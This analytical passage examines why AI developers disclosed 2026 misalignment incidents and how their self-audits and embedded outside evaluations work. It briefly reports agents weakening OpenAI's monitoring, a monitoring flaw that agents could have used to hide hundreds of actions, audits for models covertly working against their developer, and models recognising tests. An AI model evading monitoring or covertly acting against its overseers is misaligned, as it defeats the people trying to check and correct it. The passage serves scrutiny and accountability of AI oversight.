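OpenAI's announcement clearly explains the timing of Anthropic's search. Anthropic had kept the relevant records for months and began reading them two days after the announcement. Anthropic's reason for disclosing what it found is less clear. OpenAI's example may have made disclosure seem normal, and it also made people more likely to ask about other developers' tests.

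Telling the affected organizations also raised the risk that the story would become public. By July 27 three outside parties knew, counting the company that built the tests. If each independently had a one in five chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would was about 49 percent. By then publishing was only slightly worse for Anthropic than staying silent. But Anthropic had created that risk itself by notifying the victims, and it could have fixed its test environment without telling them. Notifying them is therefore better evidence that Anthropic acted on principle than the blog post that followed.

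Legal duty explains very little of the public disclosure, because even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold. Europe's rules require reports only to the authorities, which may explain why the Commission received one about the wiki. By October the White House was demanding that developers disclose incidents immediately, so government pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's later reports, two of which concerned public bodies.

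A planned share offering is harder to test as a motive because it gives a company reasons both to disclose and to keep quiet. Bad news can lower the share price, but investors can sue if the company hid a risk it knew about. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, a few months after its first disclosures and a few weeks after the visa and police cases. Financial Express presents OpenAI's framework as groundwork for OpenAI's own offering, which the company has delayed. But OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki and later disclosed the six cases, and the prospect of selling shares could explain either.

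The wish to shape regulation fits OpenAI's framework best. Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that he hoped the framework would inform "shared standards and regulations". The company is also proposing ways to report incidents to the US government. When OpenAI published the framework, Ryan was promising congressional hearings if his party won the House in November. A developer that writes the first set of criteria may influence what lawmakers later require.

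Support for a slowdown came too late to explain the first disclosures. The weekend before September 16, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. OpenAI had first promised a framework a week earlier, and the Hugging Face announcement had come more than seven weeks earlier. Slowing down wasn't an entirely new idea, since OpenAI had paused some of its training in response to the breach. But support for a slowdown may have affected how the companies presented their later reports. Chen described disclosure as part of how OpenAI could pace its work, and Anthropic argued in its September report for pacing the whole industry.

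Safety conviction is the best remaining explanation for disclosures that were embarrassing, that no outsider was likely to make, and that didn't follow a rival's example. The clearest of these is OpenAI's October report about agents weakening its monitoring. But by then the company had learned from the wiki that its staff might talk to reporters, and once employees have leaked one incident, managers have to assume they could leak the next. Openness after September is therefore weaker evidence of principle than the same openness would have been in June. The Alibaba researchers' paper doesn't have this problem, but they may have been more interested in the science than in warning anyone.

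### Who decides what to publish

Critics mainly object that OpenAI alone decides what to publish under its framework. Employees can flag cases, but OpenAI staff decide whether to make them public, and outsiders can't see the ones they reject. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that lawmakers should expand existing transparency laws. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had answered European officials while deliberately stonewalling Congress, and whether this proved that reporting should be mandatory.

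OpenAI says it began disclosing incidents because someone had to go first. There is no industry-wide standard for which cases developers should disclose or what their reports should contain, and OpenAI describes its framework as a first step toward one. The company says it leans toward publishing even when it isn't sure a case is significant, and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

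This is a fair defense of a voluntary framework, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selection. OpenAI warns that its published cases don't indicate how often misalignment happens. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly reviewing tens of thousands of events, so either company could regularly publish curious but harmless cases and withhold the damaging ones, much as polluters reported missing forms more readily than leaks. OpenAI could make such selection easier to check for, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many cases employees flagged, how many it declined to disclose, and how long the slow track was taking.

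## Why AI developers audit themselves, and how far the audits reach

Anthropic searched its old test records in July 2026 because a rival had just disclosed a breach, but developers also routinely test models before release, monitor the ones their staff use, and write up some of the results. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. How much these audits can reveal depends on who chooses what to examine and who controls what gets published.

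### Checks that developers run themselves

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, a document describing the model and its safety test results. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes one such test at Anthropic in 2024, in which an employee started a thousand copies of a model and told each to hack into a simulated target. The developer chooses the tests and decides how much of the results to publish. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company includes outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant".

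A system card can cover a subject without giving much detail. The card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models lists the public internet, partners and users as sources of training data, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

Periodic risk reports cover more than one release. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* explains that version 3.0 of the company's voluntary safety policy commits it to publishing these reports and having outside experts review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument in steps, so readers can look for the weakest one. It claims, for example, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably limit the harm. The report also lists limitations,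 such as that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the kind of model being assessed.

Some of these safeguards are themselves audits. Anthropic has automated systems that search records of what its models did inside the company, and others that block certain actions before they happen. The results mostly stay inside the company, so outsiders rarely learn how well such monitoring works. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary,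 and the evaluators had agreed not to independently reveal what OpenAI had removed.

Companies can also review their own assessments. In its own updated review, METR notes that it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the company's February 2026 risk report, along with five passages that the public version left out. Internal reviewers can see more than outsiders can, but they work for the company they are judging.

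Testing by a competitor avoids that problem but has others. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. OpenAI called it the first joint evaluation of its kind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic saw worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when people tried to misuse them, while OpenAI found that Claude models did less well against attempts to get around their safety training. By the time the results appeared, both companies had released newer models. The tests also couldn't reveal problems in models that were still private, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

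| Form of audit | Who decides the scope | Who sees the results | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The public | Anything the law doesn't require it to publish |
| Risk report | The developer, under its own policy | The public, and sometimes reviewers who get a fuller version | Confidential passages |
| Monitoring and log review | The developer | Its staff | Nearly everything, except incidents it must report by law |
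| Internal review | The developer | Its staff, and sometimes outside reviewers | The whole review |
| Tests by a rival | The two companies | Both companies and the public | Unreleased models, in the 2025 exercise |
| Embedded assessor | The developer and the assessor, by agreement | Usually the developer in full and the public in part | Whatever the agreement allows |

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

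On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead read the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

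Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Anthropic withholds the models' design because evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share design details when an assessment really needs them.

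Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval.

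Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their examiners. Payment is another concern, because audits in Gujarat worked badly while factories paid auditors directly. METR relies on donations and takes no fee, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

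Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). An evaluator with that much at stake may find it harder than METR to publish something its client dislikes.

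### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table draws on the terms thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to |
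| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | The first phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Analyze what happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo's assessors may publish their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, but it may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

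Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That gives OpenAI some reason to confirm awkward facts, since readers may suspect the worst when it refuses. But readers won't know whether the refusal concerned a serious failure or a trivial one.

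Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any engineer who approaches them without OpenAI's approval. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, on why such conversations matter: "They tell you what you're missing." She also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

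Transluce has been unusually open about the terms of its pilot assessment of OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can redact non-public information. But Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those about internal models.

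So the board may learn of a danger that the public can't read about, and it can order changes. The audit could therefore be useful even if the published version gives little detail. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is one of the main things an outsider with an employee's access could check.

### A risk report that understated the pace

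METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows what access to internal data can add to a self-audit. The study was separate from the embedded program and began before it. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. One aim was to check the part of Anthropic's August risk report on the automation of AI research.

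According to KSL, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI in the research, again with a lot of uncertainty. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

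Despite the correction, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is supposed to alert the company before the risk becomes high.

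The error made the situation look less urgent than it was, as we should expect if a company gives itself the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't prove an intention to mislead. METR's own measure relies on easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and METR reported that both its researchers and Anthropic's had doubts about how to interpret the data.

Readers can't easily check METR's work either. Under the terms of this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers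 accelerate too. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. The public therefore has METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's, but has to take it on trust.

Reviewers with less access have found different kinds of problems. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the same August report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments didn't change the reviewers' conclusions. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Someone can spot a weak argument by reading only a company's report, but needs the underlying data to tell that a number is too small.

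Outside review can also change what a developer publishes. METR (2026) issued a second version of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the changes described in the review.

### Levels of assurance and reasons to seek them

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

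Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best anyone was doing at the time, and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They wanted the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically feasible. METR's access at Anthropic looks close to level 2. Transluce's six weeks on one set of tests look closer to level 1, and neither organization could rule out deception.

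The paper also recommends that audit findings expire when the conditions behind them change. Otherwise a customer might rely on a favorable report about a model that the developer has since retrained.

Developers won't necessarily pay for any of this unless they gain from it, so the paper suggests several incentives:

- Governments could require audits of AI systems they buy, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defense.
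- Governments could settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and require developers that want public contracts to have explicit coverage. An insurer that knows it is covering these risks has a reason to ask for an audit.
- Investors, insurers and others could fund published assessments of how good the audits and auditors are.
- A nonprofit body with government approval could set standards for auditors and withdraw accreditation from poor ones, much as a similar body oversees the accountants who audit listed US companies.
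- A safe harbor could protect auditors and researchers who test systems in good faith, provided they follow established practices.

This safe harbor removes a legal risk for the people who look for problems, whereas the others would reduce a developer's penalty if it reports an incident. According to the paper, this protection must not leave victims with no one to hold liable.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and a company that insures AI. They know a lot about how audits work, but their organizations would get more business if developers took the paper's advice. This is a reason to want evidence that the incentives work, though not to reject the proposals.

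### What has actually led developers to audit

Finding faults is the most obvious motive, and it explains internal tests well, since a developer can usually fix a flaw quietly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside tests also help protect against blind spots, validate the company's claims and build trust. OpenAI's behavior partly supports the fault-finding motive. It told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, although they hadn't verified the repairs. But a private consultant could also find faults, so this motive doesn't explain why a developer would let an outsider publish the findings.

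Legal duties have influenced what companies write down. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's law and the European code. OpenAI said its older safety policy remained the foundation and went beyond what the law required. The framework describes a risk assessment that draws on tests, outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release. The law clearly prompted the document, but we can't tell whether it prompted any additional testing.

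A legal standard can also give companies a lower target than their own voluntary policies. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028, so its law can explain the 2026 agreements only if they were made to prepare for it.

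The best evidence of motive concerns political commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and both mentioned it when they announced their programs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that OpenAI admitted it was forced to act, but in the statement it quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments. ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week, but the lawsuit can't have started the negotiations, because Reuters was already reporting on them in October.

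Rivalry probably had an effect too. Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at Anthropic on September 12, and Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. But it is easy to match a competitor's promise, and what followed was more limited. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later fired, recalls seeing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed publicly. He and two other dismissed researchers think the final terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They may have a grievance, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

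The evidence that Anthropic wanted to reassure investors is mixed. METR published its findings while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the findings contradicted part of the company's own risk report. A company that only wanted to look safe would be unlikely to choose that moment. But investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. McCandlish says the work began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to accelerate, which would make the timing a coincidence.

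There is less evidence that developers audit themselves to satisfy customers or insurers. Anthropic said Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would inform the evaluations, and a favorable result from a firm that many businesses know might help sales. None of the companies' announcements mentions a buyer or insurer that insisted on an audit.

Developers may also hope that audits will persuade lawmakers not to impose stricter rules. CNA reports that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down, and the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. This motive fits the timing of the agreements, but it fits less well with OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for mandatory audits in Illinois. They may object less to rules in general than to rules that demand more than they already do.

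Developers seem to test their own models mainly because they want to find faults, while public promises and government pressure better explain why they give outsiders access. A developer that wants to fix its models needs an auditor who will find as much as possible, but one that has to keep a promise needs only an auditor whom others will accept.

### Whether the audits give false assurance

Critics of self-audits worry that companies will test what they expect to pass. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Mint in 2024 that without hard limits, a company in a race can easily convince itself that it needs to cut its tests short. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, raises a related problem with a contest in which OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unreported flaws in two of its models. The contest did not show whether OpenAI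 had fixed the flaws already known. Weedon asks whether such tests examine the risks or mainly satisfy outside demands for accountability.

The same objection applies to outsiders with little access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for having the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI. The article cites the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

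The more likely an audit was to find a problem, the more a clean result should reassure readers. Suppose readers think there is a 40 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. If the audit would catch nine out of ten such flaws, a clean result should lower that chance to about 6 percent. If it would catch only three out of ten, the chance is still about 32 percent. An audit gives false assurance when readers mistake a weak audit for a strong one. Outside auditors who see only part of a company can make this worse, because people are more likely to believe them.

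Developers can fairly reply that outsiders working alone wouldn't do better, because most of the relevant evidence is inside the company and takes expertise to interpret. McCandlish argues that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture, and METR's correction of the August report supports him. But access isn't enough by itself. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people can't audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in larger audits, but the Hugging Face investigation had the same difficulty.

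Assessors can reduce the danger by describing what they left out as carefully as what they examined. Transluce's promise to list the requests that OpenAI refused is useful for this reason. An assessor could also report what share of the relevant logs it reviewed, and how many planted test cases its methods caught. If it found only three of ten planted incidents, readers would know that a clean result was weak evidence that no real incidents had occurred.
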